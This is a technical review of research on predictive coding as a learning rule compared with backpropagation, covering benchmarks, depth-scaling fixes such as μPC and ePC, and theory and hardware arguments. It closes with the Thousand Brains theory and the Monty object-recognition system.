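These results made predictive coding respectable as a theory of how a brain might learn, but they gave engineers little reason to use it. A review, *Predictive Coding* (2021), explains that with frozen predictions, settling can be understood as converging on the same errors that backpropagation calculates. According to Zahid's team, Robert Rosenbaum's *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2021) showed that the two procedures are the same algorithm when predictions are frozen and the step size is 1.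 Zahid's team also found that in Song's exact version, each layer adds the backpropagated error to its original activity and then subtracts the original activity again.

Advocates of predictive coding therefore faced a dilemma. The more closely its weight changes match backpropagation's, the more confident researchers can be that it will work, but the less reason they have to do the extra computation that settling requires. If the weight changes differ, settling might offer some benefit, but researchers can't rely on backpropagation's record as evidence that the method will scale.

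### The argument that settling reduces interference

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge, Bogacz and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had been suppressing the most useful part of predictive coding. As the hidden units settle, they move towards the activities they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make those activities permanent. Song and colleagues call this process prospective configuration.

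In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, because it has hurt its ear. Suppose that the sight of the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and that the input and all three weights are 1.

1. **Backpropagation.** The sound was 1 too high and the smell was right. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden unit to the sound, and also the weight from the river to the hidden unit. It leaves the weight to the smell alone. Next time the hidden unit is less active, so the bear expects less salmon as well as less sound.
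2. **Predictive coding.** With the sound clamped at 0 and the smell at 1, the hidden unit settles at 0.67. At that level it predicts too little smell, which creates a positive error there. The weight to the smell rises and makes up for part of the hidden unit's lower activity.

If the learning rates are set so that one update halves the expected sound, the expected smell falls from 1 to 0.71 with backpropagation, but only to 0.88 with predictive coding. Backpropagation would correct the expected smell on later encounters with the river, but an animal might have to act before then.

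Song and colleagues measured this interference in larger networks by comparing the direction an update moved the output with the direction of the target. As networks got deeper, the two directions agreed less under backpropagation but stayed much closer under predictive coding. Test error also fell faster with predictive coding in a 15-layer network that classified pictures. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a badly chosen rate for backpropagation doesn't explain the difference.

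They then tested it under conditions that an animal might face. Predictive coding did better when the network had to learn from one example at a time, and when it had few examples. When the network alternated between two tasks, each with five kinds of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST set of small images, predictive coding forgot less of one task while learning the other. Its advantage was especially large when the researchers kept reshuffling some of the labels, so that the network had to revise part of what it had learned and keep the rest. It also did better on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network and on three standard reinforcement learning tasks.

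The theory also fitted some puzzling experiments on people. In one, volunteers moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it aside, and each background colour was usually paired with one direction of force. When blue's usual force appeared on a red background, the volunteers changed how they later moved on blue, though they had not just seen blue. A small network trained with predictive coding reproduced this because the familiar force reactivated the hidden unit for "blue" during settling. With backpropagation, that unit stayed inactive and its weights did not change.

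These experiments are the best argument for settling, because they show it doing something useful that backpropagation doesn't, but they are less persuasive as a reason for engineers to switch. Most deep networks learn from large batches of shuffled examples, which average out much of the interference, and Song and colleagues found that batch size affected backpropagation far more than it affected predictive coding. Discussing earlier work on similar effects, Zahid and colleagues asked whether the advantage in learning from single examples would persist if backpropagation used a high learning rate. They also thought it unclear whether predictive coding would still tolerate high learning rates better than backpropagation with momentum or Adam, common refinements to the weight updates that make training steadier. Song and colleagues acknowledged that settling requires a lot of computation.

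### What settling costs

The expense is easy to estimate. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, a backward sweep takes about two, so backpropagation needs about three units for each update. Millidge and colleagues put the cost of one settling step at about the same as a backward sweep. With T settling steps, an update therefore costs roughly

1 + 2T

units. Eight steps bring the total to 17, or 5.7 times as much as backpropagation. The 20 steps that Whittington and Bogacz used on MNIST bring it to 41, or nearly 14 times as much. At eight steps, predictive coding would have to learn in less than a fifth as many updates to save any computation.

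Supporters could reply that predictive coding should be judged by running time rather than total computation. All the layers of a predictive coding network can settle at the same time, while backpropagation has to work through them in order. A chip with enough processors might therefore finish each settling step in the time it takes to update one layer.

Zahid and colleagues proved that this does not help the versions that copy backpropagation. After the forward pass, the only error is at the output, and it moves down one layer per settling step. In a network with ten layers of weights, the lowest hidden layer receives no error until the ninth step. Even if all layers work in parallel, the network needs at least one step for each layer backpropagation goes through, and each step takes as long as the slowest layer. These versions can therefore at best match backpropagation's speed. In tests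 on MNIST, when there were fewer settling steps than layers, the corrections quickly stopped resembling backpropagation's and accuracy dropped.

Ordinary predictive coding has the same delay, because its errors also travel one layer at a time. But the proof doesn't rule out Song and colleagues' claim that predictive coding could learn more from each update. Zahid and colleagues left open whether it has other properties that suit neuromorphic chips.

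One way to speed up predictive coding is to change the weights after every settling step instead of waiting for the end. Researchers call this incremental predictive coding, and Song and colleagues describe it as comparable in speed to backpropagation. Another way is to build hardware in which settling is a physical process, like a set of springs coming to rest, and takes hardly any time. The proof wouldn't apply to such hardware, because it compares predictive coding and backpropagation on the same kind of machine. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) argues for dedicated hardware, and says it is still debated whether predictive coding has any computational advantage.

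### The 2024 benchmark

Until 2024 it was hard to judge how well predictive coding worked, because each group tested its own version on its own small tasks and seldom compared it with anyone else's. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024) complained that the field was avoiding its most important problem, scale. They released a software library, PCX, and a standard set of tasks. The team came mostly from Oxford and Vienna and included Bogacz, so supporters of the method were testing it themselves.

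The study compared six versions of predictive coding with backpropagation. Two used the ordinary method with different measures of output error, and a third used the incremental method. The other three nudged the output towards the right answer, nudged it away, or alternated between the two, instead of clamping it to that answer. Nudging came from equilibrium propagation, and nobody had tried it in predictive coding networks before.

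With small fully connected networks, incremental predictive coding scored 98.5% on MNIST and 89.9% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 98.3% and 89.5% for backpropagation. For photographs, Pinchetti and colleagues used convolutional networks of five, seven and nine layers in the plain VGG design, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. The photograph datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel pictures.

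| Network | CIFAR-10: predictive coding | CIFAR-10: backprop. | CIFAR-100: predictive coding | CIFAR-100: backprop. | Tiny ImageNet: predictive coding | Tiny ImageNet: backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 5 layers | 89.5% | 89.4% | 67.2% | 66.3% | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| VGG, 7 layers | 88.4% | 89.9% | 64.8% | 65.4% | 41.2% | 46.1% |
| VGG, 9 layers | 87.2% | 90.0% | 60.7% | 65.5% | 41.6% | 45.7% |
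| ResNet-18 | 70.4% | 93.2% | 29.5% | 72.3% | 16.0% | 58.0% |

*Share of test images classified correctly on the first guess, averaged over five runs, from Pinchetti and colleagues. Each figure is for the best of the six versions of predictive coding or the better of two versions of backpropagation.*

With five layers, predictive coding matched backpropagation on all three datasets, which no one had shown before on images as varied as those in Tiny ImageNet. The result depended on nudging the output instead of clamping it, as the ordinary method does. With clamping, accuracy was 88.0% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100.

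On every dataset, backpropagation did best with the 18-layer ResNet-18, while predictive coding did best with the five-layer network. Pinchetti and colleagues describe the two methods' results as comparable up to seven layers. That is a little generous for Tiny ImageNet, where the gap at seven layers was already 5 points. At 18 layers, the gap was 23 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 40 on the other two datasets. Mainstream computer vision had relied on depth for a decade, so a method that did worse with more layers had little to offer it.

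**Running time.** Pinchetti and colleagues also timed one pass through the training data on the same graphics processor.

| Network and data | Backpropagation | Predictive coding, PCX | Predictive coding, older library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 1.8 s | 1.9 s | 5.9 s |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 s | 3.9 s | 17.9 s |
| VGG, 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 1.6 s | 5.3 s | 13.5 s |
| VGG, 7 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 7.6 s | 54.6 s | 137.6 s |

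*From Pinchetti and colleagues.*

The new library was two and a half to nearly five times as fast as the old one, so poor software had caused some of the slowness. But predictive coding still took about seven times as long as backpropagation on the largest of these tasks. That agrees with the estimate above, which gives 5.7 to 8.3 times for the 8 to 12 settling steps that the team tried with seven-layer networks. PCX could not run the layers in parallel, so its running time grew with the number of layers as well as the number of steps. Better software could run the layers in parallel, but the settling steps have to follow one another on any digital chip.

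The team limited the number of settling steps to keep training times close to backpropagation's, and noted that more steps can improve accuracy. ResNet-18 used between 6 and 24 steps, so too little settling may explain some of its poor performance, although more steps would have made the method even slower.

Pinchetti and colleagues traced part of the trouble with deeper networks to the way the error spreads. At the start of settling, all the error is at the output, and each layer passes on only a fraction that depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.01 and weights of about 1, the first error to reach the layer below the output is a hundredth of the original, and the next layer down receives a ten-thousandth. In a three-layer network with this step size, the energy in the first hidden layer was about a millionth of that in the last, which leaves layers near the input with almost no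 error to learn from. A step size of 1 spread the energy evenly but made the networks much less accurate. The team could not explain why the settings that spread the energy least evenly gave the highest accuracy.

Width caused problems as well. Updating the weights with AdamW, a variant of Adam, gave the best results, but wider layers then needed smaller settling steps to keep training stable. With larger steps, accuracy collapsed to the level of guessing. Networks trained by backpropagation with the same settings did not have this problem. Researchers therefore had to retune a predictive coding network when they made it deeper or wider, whereas by 2024 laboratories were used to enlarging transformers with predictable results.

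Predictive coding did better at tasks where settling is useful after training. *Predictive Coding* (2022), a survey of the method's advantages, points out that the same network can classify inputs, generate them and complete damaged ones, depending on which units are held fixed. Pinchetti and colleagues tested some of this by having networks compress and then reconstruct pictures. An ordinary network needs one set of layers to compress and another to reconstruct, but a predictive coding network needs only the second set because it can find the compressed version by settling. With half as many layers, the incremental method had a reconstruction error of 0.0013 on photographs of faces, compared with 0.0033 for backpropagation.

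In a memory test, networks learned up to 250 pictures and then restored them from only the top half, with no visible difference from the originals. But this took 50,000 or more settling steps, and engineers would not accept that much computation just to store a few hundred pictures. The networks in both tests were also small.

A 19-layer VGG network that Pinchetti and colleagues trained by predictive coding classified only 25.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When they added a shortcut from an early layer to the final classifier, accuracy rose to 74.0%. The shortcut gave errors a much shorter path back to the early layers, which supports the explanation that they were fading as they passed through the full network. But the 19-layer network was still about 15 points less accurate than the five-layer one, and ResNet-18 had failed despite having shortcuts throughout, so networks with many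 layers needed a change to the method itself.

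## Making predictive coding work in deep networks, 2024 to 2026

After the 2024 benchmark, several groups studied why predictive coding networks lost accuracy beyond about seven layers and how to prevent it.

### Why depth defeats the basic method

Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025), in *ePC*, traced much of the trouble to the decay that Pinchetti's team had noticed in the error as it spreads down from the output. Each layer passes on only a fraction equal to the step size, λ. Ignoring the effect of the weights, the first signal to reach a layer k layers below the output is λᵏ times the original error. With a step size of 0.1, the signal shrinks to 10⁻¹⁰ of the original error over ten layers. Larger steps would preserve more of the signal, but they make settling unstable.

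Rounding makes this worse, because in the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, adding 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. The signal shrinks to that size after eight layers with a step size of 0.1, and after four with a step size of 0.01. Activities further down don't change at all until the errors above them have grown. In simulations, the error moved down the network in jumps, with longer and longer waits between them.

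The error does get through eventually. Goemaere and colleagues derived an approximate formula for its size k layers below the output after t settling steps, as a share of the original error:

C(t, k) × λᵏ × (1 − λ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ

Here C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose the k steps, out of t, at which the error moves to the next layer. It can stay at any layer for several steps before moving on. The formula assumes that the layers' predictions stay fixed and that the weights pass errors on unchanged. With λ = 0.1 and k = 10, the share is 10⁻¹⁰ after ten steps, 0.015 after 50 and 0.13 after 100. Even with exact arithmetic, ten layers would therefore need about 100 steps, and Pinchetti's team had used at most 24 for its 18-layer network. In practice, some of the deep non-linear networks that Goemaere and colleagues tested needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly.

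Researchers can easily miss the problem because activities that haven't started to move look like activities that have settled. If settling stops too early, the lowest layers keep their random starting weights. Goemaere and colleagues also suggest that only difficult or mislabelled examples may produce errors large enough to reach the lower layers, which would then learn from an unrepresentative part of the data.

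Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) found in *μPC* that the shape of the energy function also slows settling. The energy rises steeply when the activities change in some combinations and hardly at all in others, like the sides and floor of a long, narrow valley. Steps have to be small enough for the steep sides, so progress along the floor is slow. The number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, which is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. For a chain of single units with every weight equal to 1, the condition number is 1 with one hidden unit, about 48 with ten and about 4,100 with a hundred. In larger networks, Innocenti and colleagues found that it also grew with width and during training.

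Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) point out in *Error Highways* that even complete settling can leave the lower layers with almost no error to learn from. In a settled network, each layer's error is the error of the layer above multiplied by the weights between them and the slope of the non-linear function. If every layer halves the error, about a thousandth of it remains after ten layers. Backpropagation has the same weakness, called the vanishing gradient problem. Mainstream researchers have largely overcome it with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, and normalisation, which keeps activities at a steady size. Mohammadi and Ororbia let an untrained 64-layer predictive coding network settle for 10,000 steps. The error was 0.28 in layer 63, less than a millionth in layer 50, and below 10⁻¹⁷ in layer 10.

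### μPC and the dispute over its skip connections

Innocenti and colleagues designed μPC to keep signals at a steady size on the forward pass. It uses a residual network, in which skip connections add each hidden layer's input to its output. The scaling rules come from Depth-μP, which other researchers had devised for backpropagation. All the weights start as random numbers with a variance of 1. The network divides each hidden layer's output by √(NL) before this addition, where N is the width and L is the depth, and divides the final output by N.

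Dividing by √N offsets the growth from summing over N units, and dividing by √L limits the growth from adding up the layers' contributions. In a linear network scaled only for width, each layer would double the average squared activity, so 128 layers would multiply it by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. With the depth scaling, each layer increases the average by only 1/128 of its current value, so the whole network multiplies it by about 2.7.

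Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks with 128 hidden layers to about 98% accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the training data, and to about 89% on Fashion-MNIST in fewer than 15. In the 2024 benchmark, small networks trained by backpropagation had scored 98.3% and 89.5%. Innocenti and colleagues knew of no earlier local learning rule that had trained networks this deep. They could tune the learning rate and the settling step size on an 8-layer network and reuse the values on a 128-layer one, which removed much of the retuning that had made larger predictive coding networks awkward to work with.

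These tasks don't need 128 layers, however. Whittington and Bogacz had classified more than 98% of MNIST digits correctly with two hidden layers. With μPC, the condition number also still grew steeply with depth, so settling remained slow.

Mohammadi and Ororbia doubt that most layers in a μPC network learn much. When they measured the errors in a 64-layer version, the output error took thousands of settling steps to reach the early layers. Innocenti and colleagues had used only as many steps as there were hidden layers. Mohammadi and Ororbia argue that the skip connections carry a copy of the input to the final layers, which can then classify it while the layers in between hardly change. Goemaere and colleagues also found that errors still decay in μPC.

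The μPC experiments partly address this criticism. When Innocenti and colleagues used a single settling step, accuracy fell, and it fell more in deeper networks. The additional steps must therefore have helped, though perhaps only in the upper layers. The team also updated the weights with Adam, which enlarges small corrections, so even a faint error may have changed the lower weights. Freezing the lower layers at their starting weights and measuring how much accuracy drops would test this directly.

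### Highway error propagation

Mohammadi and Ororbia's alternative has no forward skip connections, so the input can reach the output only through every layer. Instead, they gave the errors a shortcut. A fixed matrix of random numbers, which they call a highway, connects the output error directly to each chosen hidden layer. At every settling step, each of these layers makes its usual adjustment and also moves in proportion to

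α × V × (output error)

where V is that layer's matrix and α sets the strength. This nudge arrives at full strength from the first step, however deep the layer is, and fades as the output error shrinks. The weights then change by the ordinary local rule. The network also normalises the activities between layers.

| Layers | MNIST: plain predictive coding | MNIST: highways | MNIST: backprop. | Fashion-MNIST: plain predictive coding | Fashion-MNIST: highways | Fashion-MNIST: backprop. |
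|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 97.8% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 88.6% |
| 16 | 35.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 42.2% | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 12.6% | 83.2% | 85.4% |
| 128 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 12.4% | 82.1% | 85.6% |

*Share of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs, from Mohammadi and Ororbia. Guessing would score 10%.*

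Without the highways, the same 64-layer network did little better than guessing. As Mohammadi and Ororbia increased α at that depth, accuracy rose from near chance to a broad plateau, then collapsed when the nudges became too strong. Not every layer needed a highway. In a 32-layer network, accuracy on MNIST was 95.6% with every layer connected and 93.9% with every fifth layer connected. With only every tenth connected, it fell to 84.0% and varied widely between runs.

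The results show that errors can reach and train the middle of a very deep network, but the added depth did not improve performance, and all the methods did best with four layers. The highways beat backpropagation on MNIST at 64 and 128 layers only because backpropagation also works poorly in deep networks without skip connections. The 128-layer network needed 384 settling steps per update, which is about 256 times as much computation as a backpropagation update, by the earlier estimate of 1 + 2T units for T steps.

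The highways also resemble Nøkland's direct feedback alignment, which needs no settling. Mohammadi and Ororbia compared their method only with plain predictive coding and backpropagation, so it's unclear how much the settling contributed.

### ePC: adjusting the errors directly

Goemaere and colleagues gave up local settling. Their method, error-based predictive coding (ePC), adjusts the errors and calculates the activities from them, the reverse of plain predictive coding.

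1. **Start.** Every hidden layer's error is zero.
2. **Run forward.** Each layer's activity is the prediction from the layer below plus its own error, so the network's output depends on all the errors at once.
3. **Run backward.** One backward sweep, the same calculation that backpropagation uses, finds how the output loss would change with each error.
4. **Adjust.** Each error moves a fraction λ of the way indicated by the sweep, minus λ times its own current value.
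5. **Repeat, then learn.** After a set number of rounds, the weights change by the ordinary predictive coding rule.

In ePC, the step size still limits how far each error moves, but it no longer weakens the signal as it travels down the network. For example, a chain might have nine hidden units and an output unit, with every weight equal to 1. If the input is 1 and the target is 2, the output starts at 1, so the error is 1. Once the chain has settled, this error is split evenly, with 0.1 at each of the ten units. With a step size of 0.1, plain predictive coding moves the lowest hidden unit by only 10⁻⁹ after nine steps. ePC moves every hidden unit's error from 0 to 0.1 in the first step, which happens to be the settled value in this chain.

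Goemaere and colleagues proved that both methods have the same settled states. In a 20-layer linear network on MNIST, ePC settled more than 100 times faster. The team then repeated part of the 2024 benchmark.

| Network | CIFAR-10: ePC | CIFAR-10: plain | CIFAR-10: backprop. | CIFAR-100: ePC | CIFAR-100: plain | CIFAR-100: backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 5 layers | 88.7% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 64.4% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
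| VGG, 7 layers | 89.0% | 77.8% | 88.9% | 66.6% | 42.9% | 66.2% |
| VGG, 9 layers | 88.8% | 76.4% | 90.0% | 61.4% | 45.7% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.2% | 53.7% | 92.4% | 68.5% | 22.8% | 69.9% |

*Share of test images classified correctly on the first guess, averaged over five runs with squared error as the loss, from Goemaere and colleagues. "Plain" is ordinary predictive coding. Its ResNet-18 figures come from Pinchetti and colleagues, whose best version reached 70.4% and 29.5%.*

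The gap at 18 layers had almost disappeared, but ePC was 5 points behind on CIFAR-100 with nine layers. With another loss function, it was 6.5 points behind with seven layers but less than a point behind with nine.

ePC has two costs for anyone who wants an alternative to backpropagation. The backward sweep isn't local, so neither a brain nor a simple circuit could use the method directly, and Goemaere and colleagues present it as a tool for simulation. Each round also takes about as much computation as a whole backpropagation update, so ePC can't save any.

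The accuracy results are strong evidence that an 18-layer network can learn with ePC, but they hardly test whether a deep network learns well when it settles fully. Goemaere and colleagues proved that ePC becomes equivalent to backpropagation with one round or very small steps, and they report that the best settings in their experiments were consistently close to backpropagation.

### Strengthening the error as it arrives

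In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), Qi, Forasassi and colleagues kept local settling and tried to cancel the decay by using precision, the weight that a network gives to each layer's error. Rao and Ballard's model had included precision through the variances σ₁² and σ₂², but machine-learning researchers usually set it to 1.

In the most successful version, a layer's precision jumps to 1/λ at the step when the error first reaches it, then returns to 1. If the step size λ is 0.05, the precision multiplies the error by 20 and the step size multiplies it by 0.05, so the error passes on undiminished.

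Qi and colleagues also changed the rule for updating the weights. During settling, the activities in the upper layers can move far from their values on the forward pass, and so can the predictions they make. The team thought that learning from these altered predictions might cause errors to accumulate in deep networks. Their "forward update" instead compares each layer's final activity with its original prediction. The network has to store that prediction until the weights change, which the team acknowledged makes the method slightly less biologically plausible. They also adapted batch normalisation, a common way of keeping activities at a steady size, so that repeated settling on the same images would not distort its running averages.

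With all three changes, a ten-layer VGG network scored 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.7% and 71.3% for backpropagation. A 15-layer version scored 53.0% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 53.2% for backpropagation and 22.9% for plain predictive coding.

Combining the changes mattered more than any single change. In the 15-layer network with the adapted normalisation, precision jumps alone lowered accuracy to 18.0%, and forward updates alone raised it only to 28.6%. The concentration of error in the upper layers, which the team had blamed for poor accuracy, can't be the whole explanation, because the team's measurements showed that the errors remained very uneven after the changes.

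Part of the improvement may have come from moving closer to backpropagation. A precision of 1/λ gives the arriving error an effective step size of 1, which Song's team used in 2020 to match backpropagation exactly. The forward update uses the original predictions, as Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley did for the same purpose.

### Learned feedback from the output

In *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment*, Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid waiting for the error to travel down through the layers. Like Mohammadi and Ororbia, they connected the output directly to every hidden layer, but in their version the connections are learned and are used to update the weights before settling begins.

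1. **Run forward.** The network makes its prediction, and the procedure clamps the output at the right answer.
2. **Make a preliminary change.** The feedback connections carry the output error to every layer, and each layer changes its weights accordingly. The predictions no longer match the activities, so every layer has an error at once.
3. **Settle.** The activities adjust for a single step.
4. **Learn.** The weights change again by the usual rule. Each feedback connection changes in proportion to the hidden unit's activity times the output error, both of which are available at its two ends.

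The last rule adapts a 1994 method by Kolen and Pollack. Casnici and colleagues showed that in a linear network, the rule aligns the feedback with the forward weights, so the error the feedback delivers resembles the one backpropagation would calculate.

A nine-layer VGG network trained with this version of predictive coding scored 82.0% on CIFAR-10 (compared with 90.0% for backpropagation), 53.8% on CIFAR-100 (65.5%) and 35.0% on Tiny ImageNet (45.5%). The best of the other predictive coding versions in the comparison scored 31.5% on Tiny ImageNet, but the comparison left out a version that had scored 41.6% in the 2024 benchmark.

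Speed was its main advantage. One pass through Tiny ImageNet took 54 seconds, compared with 38 for backpropagation and at least 158 for plain predictive coding. The team ran the layers one after another, but the method allows most of the work to happen in all layers at once. Software that does this might close the remaining gap in time, though it wouldn't close the gap in accuracy.

### The largest task with matching accuracy

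Qi's 15-layer network on Tiny ImageNet is the largest case here in which predictive coding matched backpropagation. Their accuracies differed by less than the spread between runs. However, Tiny ImageNet has only 200 classes, and the backpropagation baseline was fairly weak, since an 18-layer ResNet trained by backpropagation had scored 58.0% on the same dataset in 2024.

On full-size ImageNet photographs, a much harder task, the ten-layer predictive coding network that Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained by equilibrium propagation was 1.4 points behind backpropagation.

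### Why very wide networks learn as if by backpropagation

Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) gave a theoretical reason to expect such close results in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*. They looked for ways to scale the starting weights, the signals and the learning rate as a network grows, known as parameterisations. Three conditions had to hold at any layer width: activities start at a steady size, the output changes at a steady rate during training, and the hidden layers keep learning useful features. They added further conditions to keep the activities and the total amount of learning steady as depth increased.

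They proved that, for linear networks that settle completely, the scalings that work for predictive coding are exactly the ones that work for backpropagation. The proof covers a broad family of scalings, though other workable ones might exist outside it. Most predictive coding networks have used the standard scaling, which fails because wider layers make the output grow out of control during training.

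Under the stable scalings, the two methods' weight corrections also become the same in very wide networks. In a linear network with a single output, the energy that remains after settling is

energy = loss / s

where s is 1 plus a sum of squared products of the weights above each hidden layer. In the earlier example with one hidden unit, an input of 1, both weights equal to 1 and a target of 2, the loss before settling is ½ × 1² = 0.5, and s is 1 + 1² = 2. The energy is therefore 0.25, which agrees with the two errors of 0.5 that remain after settling.

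With N hidden units and a stable scaling, each unit's effective weight to the output is about 1/N, so s is about 1 + N × (1/N)², or 1 + 1/N. At a width of 1,000, s is about 1.001, so the energy almost equals the loss, and reducing one reduces the other. Because the correction to the output is spread across so many units, each one barely changes during settling. Whittington and Bogacz had found that the methods agree under this condition. In deep residual networks, the relative difference between the methods' corrections is proportional to depth divided by width, so it becomes negligible when a network is much wider than it is deep.

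Large language models are usually at least ten times as wide as they are deep. Innocenti and colleagues suggest that the brain is also much wider than it is deep, since the cortex has six layers and a neuron has thousands of synapses. If so, the brain could carry out something close to backpropagation using only local changes. The comparison is loose, because the six layers are not a stack like the layers of a deep network, and signals pass through many areas of the cortex.

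The team tested the theory on non-linear networks, including a 10-layer convolutional network on ImageNet and a 12-block transformer that predicted the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare's writing. It measured whether the two methods' corrections pointed in the same direction. In networks that were much wider than they were deep, the directions matched almost perfectly as long as settling seemed complete.

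These experiments don't show that predictive coding can train a good image classifier or language model. Each ran for only 100 training steps, partly because settling took so much computation. The deepest networks needed up to 100,000 settling steps for each update. The convolutional networks were also tiny, with at most 32 channels per layer.

### Fewer examples and sequences

Predictive coding could still be worth its extra computation if it learned from fewer examples or updates, but the 2026 theory weakened one reason to expect this. Earlier work had shown that predictive coding quickly escapes saddle points, which are flat regions of the loss where backpropagation can stall because the corrections are tiny. Innocenti and colleagues found that this advantage depends on networks that are deeper than they are wide and use the standard scaling, which makes them unstable as they grow. Skip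 connections make depth manageable but remove the advantage.

Song's experiments on learning from single examples and changing tasks are the better evidence for an advantage. Goemaere and colleagues want to repeat such tests in deeper networks because they don't know whether the benefits would persist or were "artifacts of sPC's poor signal propagation" (sPC is their name for plain predictive coding). This doubt is serious because lower layers change little if the error hardly reaches them, and a network that changes little may also forget little. μPC was trained for five passes through MNIST, a fifth of the number in the 2024 benchmark, but that compares one kind of predictive coding with another.

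There is even less evidence for sequences. The Shakespeare transformer shows that predictive coding can produce the right corrections for a next-character task, but it was trained for only 100 steps. That is too few to tell how well a fully trained model would write, or whether it would need less text than one trained by backpropagation.

### The case for analog hardware

In *Can We Scale Predictive Coding?*, a plain-language account of the theory, Innocenti writes that "it is clear that to beat BP [backpropagation] we need analog implementations". If both methods make the same corrections, they need the same number of updates, but on a digital chip each predictive coding update takes more computation because the network has to settle first. An analog circuit could avoid most of that extra computation by settling physically, and all its layers could then change their weights at once. Innocenti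 estimates that this could speed up training by a factor roughly equal to the network's depth, provided settling is fast enough.

Goemaere and colleagues agree that the decay of errors need not be a problem for such a chip, because it could run the equivalent of millions of settling steps a second on very little power. But electrical noise and imperfect components would cause other problems. Transformers are also a problem, because self-attention compares every word with every other and so isn't local.

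No suitable hardware existed when Goemaere and colleagues wrote, and they thought their results gave developers little reason to build it. Their best digital networks had used settings close to backpropagation, whereas a physical circuit would settle completely. This may matter less in wide networks, where in theory even complete settling gives nearly the same corrections as backpropagation. But the trained network would then be no more accurate, so the case for building a chip would depend on its speed and energy use.

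## Complete brain-inspired systems and what their tests showed, 2021 to 2026

Besides proposing new learning rules, researchers have built whole systems based on theories of the brain as alternatives to mainstream models. One came from Jeff Hawkins and his colleagues, who had developed a new theory of the cortex since their work on HTM.

### The Thousand Brains theory and Monty

In the hierarchy that Hawkins described in 2004, only the higher regions of the cortex represented whole objects. The Thousand Brains theory, which he and his colleagues proposed in 2017, holds that every cortical column learns complete models of objects, although each receives signals from only a small patch of skin or retina. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) describes such a model as a set of features at locations in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the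 object. A column builds the model through movement. As a fingertip moves over a mug, for example, its column records a curved wall, a rim a few centimetres higher and a handle to one side. Many columns do this at once and agree on what the object is by voting.

The Thousand Brains Project built the first system based on the theory and named it Monty, after Vernon Mountcastle. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty's three parts. Sensor modules turn raw data into a common format, learning modules play the part of columns, and a motor system moves the sensors. All messages between the parts describe features at a position and orientation in space, so engineers can replace one type of module without changing the others.

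Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, published the first measurements of Monty's performance. The task was to name an object and work out how far it had turned from its standard position. The team used 77 household objects, such as mugs, boxes and cutlery, and showed them to Monty one at a time in a simulator. During training, Monty received each object's name and rotation. To recognise an object later, it goes through these steps:

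1. **Sense.** A sensor module examines a small patch of the surface. For the point at its centre, it reports the location, the direction the surface faces, how it curves, and its colour.
2. **List the possibilities.** The learning module compares this report with the points stored for every object it knows. For each one, it calculates how the object would have to be turned for the point to match. Each combination of object, rotation and location is a hypothesis.
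3. **Move.** The sensor moves a short distance. For every hypothesis, the module calculates where on the object the sensor should now be.
4. **Compare.** The module checks the new report against the features stored near that location. A matching shape raises the evidence for the hypothesis, and a mismatch lowers it. Colour can raise the evidence but can't lower it.
5. **Stop.** The module gives its answer when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or when it runs out of steps.

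Monty can also choose where to move its sensor. If the two leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it moves the sensor to where their stored shapes differ most, which is the mug's handle.

Because learning modules vote, adding more of them reduced the number of movements needed in the tests, while accuracy stayed about the same. Suppose one module's sensor seems to be on the rim of a mug and a second module's sensor is 8 cm away. The first module uses this distance to calculate where on the mug the second sensor should be, and sends the result as a vote. The second module then raises the evidence for any of its own hypotheses that match the vote. The modules therefore have to agree on the object's position and rotation as well as its name.

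Monty correctly identified 98.6% of the objects at rotations used in training and 93.0% at new ones. With new rotations and noisy sensors, it scored 88.1%. When the team also made every surface the same blue, it still scored 73.1%, so it relied mostly on shape.

### Monty against vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to patches of an image. One started from random weights. Another was trained on 14 million ImageNet pictures and then on the household objects. Both received pictures of the whole object, with depth information. To keep the comparison fair, the team let Monty's sensor turn in place but not move around the object.

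After one view of each object, Monty correctly named about 50% of them at new rotations, compared with about 30% for the transformer that started from random weights. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. The pretrained transformer learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at estimating their rotation.

The team also taught both systems the objects one at a time, without returning to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly over the 77 objects. The pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

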